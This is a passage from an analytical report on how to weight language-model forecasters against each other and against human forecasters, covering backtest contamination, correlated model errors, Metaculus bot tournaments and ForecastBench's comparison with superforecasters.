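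The remaining gain of 0.009 could easily be luck. If logistic regression's forecasts were typically 10 percentage points away from 50%, the standard error of its gain over a constant 50% forecast would be about 0.010. Douven's significance tests compare the learned methods with the plain mean, so they don't test this gain.

The AUC provides better evidence that the methods learned something. Moving every forecast toward 50% doesn't change their order, so it can't raise the AUC. The learned methods raised it from 0.498 to 0.633 and 0.657, with a standard error of about 0.06 on 94 questions, so they probably found some information that the mean loses. The neural network found at least as much as logistic regression but was still overconfident, as we would expect after training on contaminated questions, where the models deserve more trust than they do on new ones.

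It is less clear that this information came from complementary errors. Douven found that the size of a model's weight in the logistic regression had a correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and −0.08 with its accuracy ranking. With only 15 models, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.52 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Nine of the 15 models got negative weights. Douven takes this as further evidence that the method uses the differences between models' errors. But a negative weight also makes sense for a model that tends to give higher probabilities to events that don't happen than to events that do. All five small models did this on the original questions, with AUCs between 0.39 and 0.45. Reversing such a model's forecasts is useful even without other models to combine them with.

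The same explanation fits Douven's search for short formulas, which he repeated 50 times. Eight models appeared in the results every time, including three of the weakest by Brier score. He argues that a method wouldn't choose those three if it merely picked out experts. But they were the three with the lowest AUCs, and all eight were among the nine models whose AUCs were furthest from 0.5 in either direction. The search may therefore have chosen models for the information each one carried on its own.

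Claude Haiku is an exception and the best evidence for Douven's view. Its AUC was close to 0.5, so reversing its forecasts would add little, yet it appeared in 98% of the searches. Subtracting its forecast may remove a bias it shares with Gemini Pro. To separate these explanations, a future study could correct each model individually for overconfidence and reversed forecasts, then test whether combining the models still helps. Douven recommends using at least 200 to 300 clean questions.

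His models also did much worse than Manifold's traders, with Brier scores 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as those of market prices on each model's cutoff date. This comparison is weak evidence about models with search tools, which can read the same news as traders.

### What clean records cost

The simplest remedy is to use only questions that resolved after every model's cutoff. This left Douven with 94 of his 254 questions, and 48 of the original 208. The newest model determines the size of the set, so adding one recent model can make most of the other models' records unusable. Paleka and colleagues point out that the period available for testing is also shrinking, because developers release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster.

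In a short period, one major event can also affect many of the questions. Suppose many answers depend on a toss-up election. A model that assumes one winner will do very well or very badly, while a model that considers both possibilities will finish in the middle. The top-ranked model is then likely to be one that guessed the winner correctly. Testing models from several starting dates remedies this, but again requires more clean questions.

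Frozen evidence, meaning pages saved before the outcome, prevents leaks through search. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 334 questions with news collected afterwards and 130 with news saved on the day each question opened. The models' scores on the two sets were not significantly different, possibly because the models read short summaries of articles instead of live pages with sidebars. But the test was too small to rule out an inflation of about 0.04, and the two sets contained different questions. Metaculus's experts had answered only 41 of the 130 questions with saved news, too few to set weights between people and models.

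*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) raises a different objection, that frozen pages prevent a model from searching freely. Its alternative screens live search results for leaks, but the screening program has access to the answer. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports that the program once withheld a legitimate award prediction because the prediction turned out to be right.

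Wang and colleagues instead combined an archive of 20 million news pages, all saved before July 1, 2026, with live pages that a program screened without seeing the question. They tested eight models on 287 questions about events after that date. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a Brier score of about 0.209 without search, 0.180 with the archive alone and 0.173 with both. Across the models, the archive provided about four-fifths of the improvement from search, so most of that improvement can't have come from leaked pages.

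This design still depends on accurate cutoffs. Claude Opus 5.5's stated cutoff is June 2026, which leaves almost no gap before the test date, and the cutoffs for several other models are estimates. But without search, the best model scored only 0.202, so no model seems to have learned many of the answers in training. The researchers also wrote some questions when the outcomes were already visible, and freezing the evidence can't fix that.

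| Approach | What it prevents | Example | Usable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions after every cutoff | Answers from training data | Douven | 94 of 254 |
| News saved when a question opens | Answers from search | Lu | 130 of 464, with expert forecasts on 41 |
| Recent questions and a frozen archive | Both of these | Wang and colleagues | 287, with market prices on 54 |
| Live questions | Both of these, and hindsight in choosing questions | Metaculus, spring 2026 | 297 in a season, with Pro forecasts on 99 |

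None of these samples is large enough to justify unequal weights for forecasters who are nearly equal. In the earlier example with Brier scores of 0.19 and 0.20, estimated weights needed about 450 questions to perform as well as equal weights. Adding contaminated questions is a poor way to reach that number. Using Douven's original 208 questions instead of his 94 clean ones would reduce random error by about a third but also widen the gap between large and small models from 0.028 to 0.091.

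Zhang and Stadie argue that researchers can keep old questions if they correct the scores. Their method compares the model with a similar one that can't have learned the answers, and attributes any extra advantage on the older questions to contamination. They applied it to leading models and found one clear case, a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff. They found no significant contamination in five other models that had looked suspicious, but the method could have missed effects smaller than roughly 0.05 to 0.10. Most of the skill differences that weights need to reflect are smaller than that, so the correction can identify a badly contaminated record but can't yet produce precise weights from it.

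Backtests are more useful for comparing two versions of a bot that run on the same model and read the same saved news. Both versions draw on the same training data, so much of the contamination cancels out. Even then, a prompt that helps the model recall an answer can look like one that helps it forecast. A developer can use old questions to narrow down the options, but should choose the final version and set its weight in a combined forecast using questions whose answers nobody knew when the bot made its forecasts.

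## Tests of language-model pools: learned weights and shared errors

ForecastBench, which uses live questions, has now run long enough to provide large samples of mostly uncontaminated forecasts. Peng and colleagues used its data to test whether combining two weaker models with learned weights can produce a better forecast than the best model's. It often can, but much of the gain seems to come from correcting a bias that the models share. Shared errors also limit how much a pool of models can add, and so how much weight it should get relative to human forecasters.

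### Pairs of weaker models

The data cover 30 rounds of forecasting between July 2024 and June 2026. Peng and colleagues kept one version from each model series and sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups. Each group had 7 to 18 models that had all answered the same set of yes/no questions, some of which were parts of a larger question. The sets ranged from 1,006 to 2,969 questions. In each group, they found the model with the best Brier score and then tried every pair of the remaining models, for a total of 1,121 pairs across all groups.

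They fitted each pair's weights on a random half of the group's questions and tested them on the rest. Their main method is a version of the linear pool in which the weights can't be negative but don't have to add up to 1, and the result is capped at 100%.

| How the pair was combined | Pairs that matched or beat the group's best model | Groups with at least one such pair | Pairs that matched or beat both members |
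|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear weights | 28.1% | 11 of 16 | 95.7% |
| Learned log-odds weights | 7.5% | 8 of 16 | 91.2% |
| Plain mean | 6.2% | 8 of 16 | 65.7% |
| Log-odds mean | 4.6% | 8 of 16 | 61.5% |

Larger pools added little. With learned linear weights, a pool of three weaker models matched or beat the best model in 12 groups, and pools of four or five did so in 11. The best pool of five did no better even though it was more likely to win by luck, since there are many more possible pools of five than pairs.

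### Hindsight and recalibration

The figure of 11 groups out of 16 depends on hindsight, because it counts a group as a success if any pair won on the test questions. A group of 16 models has 105 such pairs, and a user couldn't know which would win. The 28.1% is a better guide to what a user could expect from a pair chosen in advance. Peng and colleagues also used the test scores to identify the best model, but this makes it harder for the pairs to win, since the top score is probably partly luck.

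The random split also makes the test easier than real use. The training half included questions from the same weeks as the test half, and sometimes other parts of the same question. For example, the weights might be fitted on whether it would rain in both of two cities and tested on whether it would rain in only the first. In separate analyses of politics and finance, the researchers kept all parts of a question together, and 22% of pairs still succeeded in politics and 82% in finance. But they did not train on earlier questions and test on later ones, as a user would have to.

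A larger problem is that the learned weights can lower the combined forecast as well as set each model's influence, because they don't have to add up to 1. In one group's best pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large 0.23, for a total of 0.68. If both models forecast 50%, the aggregate is 34%, and it can never go above 68%. This pair had a Brier score of 0.152, compared with 0.180 for the group's best single model, but some of that gain may come from lowering every forecast.

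In one of the finance results, the best "pair" gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.54 and its partner a weight of zero, so it used only Claude's forecasts. It scored 0.201, while the group's best model scored 0.247, barely better than always forecasting 50%.

The weights of the best pairs suggest that this matters across the whole study. In nine groups the weights added up to between 0.66 and 0.80, and the pair matched or beat the best model in eight. In the other seven the weights added up to between 0.99 and 1.06, and the pair did so in only three. Those seven are the groups that include Claude Haiku 4.5, from late 2025, so they contain most of the newest models. Combining current models will therefore probably bring a smaller gain than the overall results suggest.

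Like the linear pool, the log-odds pool can learn to give one model more weight than the other. But it can't lower all the forecasts, because scaling log odds moves them toward or away from 50%. Learning weights raised its success rate by only 3 percentage points, compared with 22 for the linear pool. In the group with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, learned weights succeeded for 27 of 28 pairs in the linear pool and 2 of the same 28 in the log-odds pool. If the main benefit came from giving the better model more influence, the two pools should have gained similar amounts.

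Peng and colleagues tested whether recalibration could explain the gains from pairing models. They corrected each weaker model separately with a form of Platt scaling that can also shift all its forecasts up or down. The best corrected model matched or beat the group's best uncorrected model in 7 of the 16 groups, but the best pair in only 2. They conclude that recalibration can't generally explain the gains.

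The control suggests that combining models adds something, but the comparison favors the pairs. In the largest group, the researchers picked the best of 136 pairs but the best of only 17 corrected models, both in hindsight. They also fitted the pairs' weights to the Brier score, which the test used, but fitted the corrections to the log score. A fairer test would correct every model first and then combine pairs with weights that add up to 1.

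### Which model is hardest to replace

Aitchison and colleagues, of the forecasting company Mantic, studied how to choose models for a pool limited to five forecasts per question. They used 113 yes/no questions from Metaculus's bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The candidates were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions. The researchers allowed at most three forecasts from any one model and scored all 101 possible combinations.

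The best team used two forecasts from the specially trained model, one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi. The researchers then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it. They used a log score on which always forecasting 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, removing the specially trained model lowered it by 0.6, and removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the others'.

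GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each have a low value because either can replace the other. Dropping both might hurt the team's forecasts much more than dropping one. Weighting similar models by what each one adds could therefore give the group as a whole too little weight.

Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, and they report no confidence intervals. Even the ranking of contributions is uncertain, although they consider it robust and the exact sizes only indicative. If removing Grok 4 typically moved the team's forecast by 4 percentage points, the difference in scores would have a standard error of at least 1 point, so the 1.7 points could be mostly luck. All five models read evidence collected in advance. They might have disagreed more if they had run their own searches.

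The result fits the theory that a forecaster's value depends on both its accuracy and how its errors correlate with the others'. But adding different models doesn't always help. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), models and people judged business ventures before the outcomes were known. The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better than every combination tested, including those of the top three models and of all 20. The evaluators differed greatly in skill, so the weaker ones diluted the best one's judgment.

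### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on that leaderboard, and by 7 points on another with 349 models.

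Accuracy mattered more on the smaller leaderboard. The researchers' estimates imply that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions both got wrong. The best models from different companies may therefore be less independent than they appear. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

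In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, then calculated each forecast's error by subtracting the outcome (0 or 1). The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Removing 154 questions whose answers the models had probably memorized raised the mean to 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise".

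That conclusion is too strong, because errors measured against outcomes include luck. Two forecasters who both gave every event's true chance would have a correlation of 1 on this measure, even though neither had made a mistake. On the 414 remaining questions, the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.100, so luck probably contributed no more than about that. The models averaged 0.234. If luck contributed the full 0.100, the correlation between the models' own errors would be roughly

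(0.78 × 0.234 − 0.100) / (0.234 − 0.100) = 0.62

With less luck, the correlation would be between 0.62 and 0.78, which is still high. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports similar correlations, from 0.53 to 0.69, on a related task in which three models judged how prediction-market questions had resolved. The likely cause of the shared errors was evidence that was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading for all three models.

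Spiro's three models also overestimated the chance of Yes by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Averaging can't remove a bias that every model shares, but weights that add up to less than 1 can reduce it. Peng and colleagues' older groups contain models from the same generation, so a similar bias probably explains their low weights.

### The effective number of forecasters

Suppose N forecasters are equally accurate, each with error variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The error variance of their average is s² × (1 + (N − 1)r)/N. The average of k independent forecasters would have variance s²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

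k = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent forecasters. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so even a thousand such models would count as less than 1.7.

| Correlation of errors | 2 models | 3 models | 10 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
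| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated markets in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet on the correct answers to questions about common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market got 67.6% of the questions right, while a single copy working alone got 70.2%. The market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the number of copies increased from 5 to 40.

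Using different models lowered the correlation. Across four small models from different developers it was 0.40, at which ten forecasters would count as 2.2 independent ones. The researchers also traced much of the similarity to preference optimization, a stage of training that teaches a model to favor answers that raters prefer. In two versions of the Tulu 3 model, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in one and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the other.

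These exact correlations may not apply to forecasting, because the questions had known answers and many were designed to elicit the same mistake. But the formula implies that extra copies soon stop helping when their errors are strongly correlated.

A user can sometimes lower the correlation without finding new models. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, which reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear change in accuracy. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) recommends dividing the available documents among the copies so that they don't all repeat the same errors. The mathematical argument for this assumes that each document adds an independent error, but several news reports based on one press release would not. Discussion seems to improve accuracy in groups of different models but not among copies of one model, according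 to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026).

### Whether people adopt the models' errors

Human forecasters are a less independent check on models if they consult those models first. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. He compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast from February 2023 or later. The crowd tended to move toward the forecasts of his three models, with a correlation of 0.20. But the crowd and the models could both have been moving toward the truth.

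After adjusting for the eventual outcome, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved about 2% of the way toward the models' forecasts. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3% to 7%, which rules out heavy copying but not a small effect. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. It also used models from later years and covered only the first months after ChatGPT's release, when fewer forecasters would have used such tools than today.

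*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment with 991 people that tested whether a shared AI assistant would make a group's forecasts too similar and its combined forecast worse. The data did not consistently support this, but the participants answered only six questions, too few to settle the matter.

People and models can share errors without any copying. Spiro compared average biases in five subject areas and found that the crowd's biases before ChatGPT's launch had a correlation of 0.87 with the models'. He suggests that the models learned human biases from their training text. The evidence is weak because it covers only five areas. The correlation fell to −0.28 after the launch, but that change was not statistically significant either.

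Peng and colleagues also cite a finding by Jeddi and others that the more accurate a model is, the more its forecasts tend to correlate with those of human crowds. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because accurate forecasts are all close to the truth. A user who wants people's independent judgment can still ask them to record their forecasts before consulting a model.

### Dividing weight within a family of models

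A user should combine similar models with each other before weighing them against people. Otherwise, the models' total weight depends on how many versions happen to be in the pool. Suppose a human team and ten models are equally accurate, and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and 0.3 with the team's. The table gives the aggregate's error variance as a share of a single forecaster's.

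| Method | Team's weight | Each model's weight | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all 11 equally | 9% | 9% | 0.587 |
| Count the family as one forecaster | 50% | 5% | 0.560 |
| Count the family as 1.56 forecasters | 39% | 6% | 0.533 |
| Best possible weights | 33% | 7% | 0.529 |

Using the effective number gives nearly the best result here, and even counting the family as one forecaster beats counting every model. The choice matters more when the team is better than the individual models. If the team's error variance were half of each model's, with the same correlations, its best weight would be 60%. Weighting all 11 forecasters equally would then make the aggregate's error variance almost 50% higher than necessary.

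Equal weights are a sensible default within a model family, because small differences in past accuracy are mostly noise. But it makes sense to drop a version that is clearly worse than the others.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that leading models from different companies may belong to the same family. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found that the statistical models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub also fell into a few families, with correlations often above 0.95 within a family and much weaker or negative ones between families. Ten models with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to only about 1.05 independent forecasters.

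A user can start grouping models before any questions resolve, because models that give nearly identical forecasts must also make nearly identical errors. Adding another version to an existing family should change little. In the example, an eleventh model would raise the family's effective number from 1.56 to 1.57 and lower the team's weight by about 0.1 percentage points.

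## Live tournaments and leaderboards: how well a model's record predicts its next results

Two public projects score language models on live questions, which avoids most of the contamination that distorts backtests. Metaculus's FutureEval picks the best bots on one set of questions and tests them on another, so it shows how well a good record predicts later results. ForecastBench collects far more forecasts from each model, but its records are harder to turn into weights because its entrants can see market prices and its human forecasts date from 2024.

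### How FutureEval picks its team of bots

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a leaderboard of models run on the same fixed prompt, tournaments for developers' own bots, and human forecasts to compare them with. The main tournament repeats every four months and pays $50,000 in prizes.

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Metaculus chose a team of ten bots by total peer score on the 198 bot-only questions, then tested it against ten Pros on the other 99. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024) explains that the team is chosen first because, with so many bots, a few would probably beat the Pros on any 99 questions by luck.

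The Pros had three days to forecast each question. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that period, so the news available to them was at least as recent.

The table shows how bot teams of different sizes did. The last column illustrates each average score with the probability the bots would have given the actual outcome if the Pros had given it 80%.

| Bots in the team | Season | Head-to-head score against the Pros | Bots' probability if the Pros gave 80% |
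|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | Spring 2026 | −4.51 | 76% |
| Top 10 | Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Top 10 | Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |
| All 274 | Summer 2026 | −12.08 | 71% |

Selection clearly helped. In the spring, teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2, and Metaculus could not tell which of those sizes was best. Beyond ten, the score fell with each increase in size until it leveled off at about 50 bots.

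In the published rankings, six of the ten bots that Metaculus picked for their results on the bot-only questions were also among the ten highest-scoring bots on the 99 shared questions. Ten bots picked at random from the 173 would include, on average, 0.6 of those top scorers. But the selection missed some good bots, such as cassi, which narrowly failed to make the team and then ranked fourth among the bots on the shared questions.

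This evidence is about other questions from the same weeks, not about the harder problem of setting weights today for next season's questions. Metaculus drew the Pros' questions at random from each week's upcoming bot questions, so a developer who improved a bot in March raised its score on both sets.

Individual scores were also a poor guide to how the two teams would compare. On the shared questions, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. The Pros averaged 22.6 peer points, while the six highest-ranked team bots averaged 18.0. Yet the gap between the two teams was only 1.25 points, so combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the Pros. A likely reason is that the Pros could read each other's forecasts and comments before settling on their own, so averaging had less to add. The difference could also be noise, since the team gap has a margin of error of 3.6 points.

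### Six seasons against the Pros

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer interval is an estimate based on the p-values Wilson reports, 0.935 for the summer gap and 0.784 for the change since spring. Both imply a standard error of a little over 3 points.

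After the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus saw no clear trend in the first four seasons, and the bots' true level might have been about −15 throughout. Anyone setting weights then had a year of consistent evidence that the Pros were much better. By the next comparison, in spring 2026, the gap had shrunk by about 19 points, roughly four times the standard error of the change. Although the earlier record was accurate for the old bots, weights based on it would have been far too low for the new ones.

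Over the two 2026 seasons combined, the bot team was about 1 point behind, with an interval from roughly −4 to +2. That is too close to justify weighting the two teams unequally. The bots did slightly worse on yes/no questions alone. In spring, they scored −2.5 on 63 yes/no questions and −5.0 on nine multiple-choice questions, but +3.5 on questions that asked for a number. These samples are so small that even the direction of the differences is uncertain.

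The Pros had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The scores varied much less from question to question than in the second quarter of 2025, with a standard deviation of about 18 points, down from 42. The two teams must have disagreed less or made fewer extreme errors. If they disagreed less, there is less to gain from combining their forecasts than there was a year earlier.

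### How much one season says about one bot

The average score of each of the ten leading bots of spring 2026 had a standard error of about 2.2 points after 297 questions. If two bots' scores vary independently, a true gap of 2 points between them would become statistically significant only after roughly 2,700 questions. That would take nine seasons, or three years, and few bots stay the same for even one year.

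Shorter records predict later results less reliably. The bot futuresearch answered only 51 of the questions and winstonBot answered 137, and both had average scores that would have ranked in the top five. Metaculus ranks bots by total score instead, which put futuresearch 41st and winstonBot 21st. Ranking by total makes it harder to win prize money through luck on a few questions, and it encourages bots to answer everything. It is less suitable for setting weights, because a total mixes accuracy with participation. A user would do better to take each bot's average and shrink it toward the field's average, with more shrinkage for bots that answered fewer questions.

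Developers changed their bots during the season, but Metaculus kept its own standard bots fixed, so the standard bots are better evidence about differences between models. They all used the same prompt. The table shows their average peer scores against each other, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | High reasoning effort | Ordinary setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.3 (7.2 to 15.5) | 4.6 (1.3 to 7.8) |
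| GPT-5.2 | 8.6 (5.1 to 12.1) | 6.5 (3.7 to 9.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.9 (6.4 to 11.5) | 6.2 (2.9 to 9.5) |

At high effort, the older GPT-5.1 scored 2.7 points above GPT-5.2, but at the ordinary setting it scored 1.9 points below. These scores don't show that either version forecasts better. OpenAI's older o3 model, the clear winner among the standard bots in the second quarter of 2025, scored 8.5, almost the same as GPT-5.2 at high effort.

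Outside developers' results are no clearer. In Metaculus's survey, using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast correlated with a bot's score at 0.42, the highest of any feature, while using one of Anthropic's Opus models had a correlation of about zero. Neither correlation was statistically significant after correction. Some developers reported that newer models had not always improved their forecasts.

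The software around the model has become more important. The best standard bot, which runs a single prompt, finished first in the first quarter of 2025 and second of 96 in the next. Developers who built elaborate research systems then overtook it, and it came 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, even though Metaculus kept adding newer models. A model's record with a plain prompt therefore predicts the results of a bot built on that model less well than it used to.

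### People and bots in the same contest

A forecaster's record in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, depends heavily on who else took part. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (Metaculus, 2026) reports that a standard bot running Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, in the top 7%. But only 51 entrants had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, and among them it was also 37th, well below the middle. In the fall, the same bot came 23rd of 42 such entrants. The model had not changed, so its improvement from the 73rd percentile to the 55th, counting from the top, came from luck, different questions or different opponents.

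By August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the August 20 leaderboard, where three bots, laertes, cassi and manticAI, were in the top five. All three had been among the leaders of the spring bot tournament, either on the bot-only questions or over the whole season. This suggests that a developer's success can last from one season to the next, even if the bot changes. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares these contests to exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head tests.

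### How ForecastBench makes records comparable

ForecastBench asks its entrants 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe two types:

- **Dataset questions.** A program writes 250 of these from regularly updated data, such as economic series, share prices, counts of riots and protests, and Wikipedia tables. One asked whether a measure of expected inflation would be higher in a year.
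- **Market questions.** The other 250 come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether the US would report 10,000 bird flu cases before 2026.

A forecaster's overall score gives both question types equal weight. On the tournament leaderboard, where developers may use any tools, entrants also receive each market question's price from about ten days before the forecasts are due.

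The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts forecasters' scores for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Dataset questions have no market, so the institute estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together, using forecasters who answered several batches to link the batches.

Suppose superforecasters scored 0.10 on an early batch of questions and a new model scored 0.15 on a later one. An older model answered both batches, scoring 0.12 and then 0.18. The later batch appears 0.06 harder, so the new model's adjusted score is 0.09, slightly better than the superforecasters'. But if the older model's knowledge went out of date between the batches and this added 0.02 to its later score, the later batch was only 0.04 harder, and the new model's adjusted score should be 0.11, slightly worse than theirs. To limit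 this problem, the institute excludes models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Each additional link between batches still adds some uncertainty. GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so Bastani and colleagues call that comparison fully extrapolated.

The market adjustment also has a weakness, because it assumes that beating the market is equally hard on easy and difficult questions. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score rises by 0.03, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.02. Entrants therefore look better on questions where the market is uncertain. About half of the market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to beat the price. The superforecasters' mix of questions happened to make almost no difference to their score, but other entrants' mixes may affect theirs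 more.

The leaderboard converts the adjusted scores to a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √(Brier score)) × 100

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one that always predicts 50% scores 50. The index is easier to read than the Brier score but worse for setting weights. On a single question, it equals the probability given to the actual outcome, and scoring by that probability rewarded exaggeration in the die example. Averaging the index across questions would therefore reward exaggeration too. ForecastBench mostly avoids this by averaging the Brier scores first.

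The index can also change when a forecaster's record does not. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though they had made no new forecasts and were still 0.0173 better than the market on the Brier scale. The index fell because the institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions back in before computing it, and newer questions had raised that average by more than a third. Anyone using ForecastBench to set weights should therefore record the adjusted Brier score, not the index.

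### How stable the rankings are

A new entrant waits 50 days before joining the tournament leaderboard, because the institute found that it needs about that long to estimate accuracy reliably. According to Dominus, the institute measured the stability of market rankings at 0.8 to 0.9 after that wait, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. About 70% of the models in the top quarter stayed there, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

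These rankings are much steadier than those of the Good Judgment Project's ordinary forecasters, which had a correlation of 0.38 from one season to the next. This is partly because ForecastBench gives each model many more questions over a shorter time. Its entrants also range from old models with no tools to systems that use several new models, which makes them easy to rank. Stable rankings across such a varied field don't show that the order of the top five reflects differences in skill. Even selecting the top quarter would include some models that soon drop out of it.

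The rankings also do little to predict how well a developer's next model will forecast. Bastani and colleagues estimated in fall 2025 that the best models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, two versions released three months apart would differ by 0.004, a smaller difference than even ForecastBench can reliably detect. Progress is easier to see over longer periods. GPT-4 had an adjusted score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released nearly two years later, had 0.101. Users can reasonably expect models to improve from year to year, but not with every release.

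### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In fall 2025, the superforecasters led ForecastBench with a score of 0.081. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would catch up in November 2026, with a confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By early 2026, the projected date had moved to 2027.

The models caught up sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of four leading submissions was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters' median forecast. The table gives each submission's p-value from a test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters.

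| Developer | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two submissions) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

A high p-value here means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. The superforecasters were still first in the institute's overall table, published with the announcement. A p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 standard errors, so xAI's and Google DeepMind's entries may well have been somewhat worse. The evidence that Cassi matched the superforecasters is stronger, because its overall score was almost the same as theirs and it ranked above them on market questions. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines forecasts from several models.

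The test can't detect small differences, mainly because the superforecasters have only 57 resolved market questions. Those count for half of their overall score, and their 521 dataset questions count for the other half. Dominus's confidence intervals imply that a gap between Cassi and the superforecasters on market questions would need to be about 0.024 to be statistically significant. In the earlier example of a human team and a model, a gap of 0.01 moved the best weight from 50% to 58%. Forecasters at "parity" on ForecastBench could therefore still differ enough, in either direction, to change how they should be weighted.

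Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates. Good Judgment's own superforecasters discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Teamwork made people more accurate in the Good Judgment Project's experiments, which supports the objection. The age of the human forecasts doesn't favor the models as long as the difficulty adjustment works, but the comparison depends more on that adjustment each month. The human scores also don't show how accurate superforecasters are now that they can use language models.

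Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. Two of the institute's examples of market questions asked whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both depend heavily on existing data, which models can process quickly. If Good Judgment's clients ask about newer and less documented risks, as it says they do, ForecastBench scores may overstate how much weight models deserve on the clients' questions.

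Another objection, from a participant in one of the institute's surveys quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, is that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Luck probably raised the top-ranked system's score. It is less likely to explain why 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions in July, although some came from the same developers.

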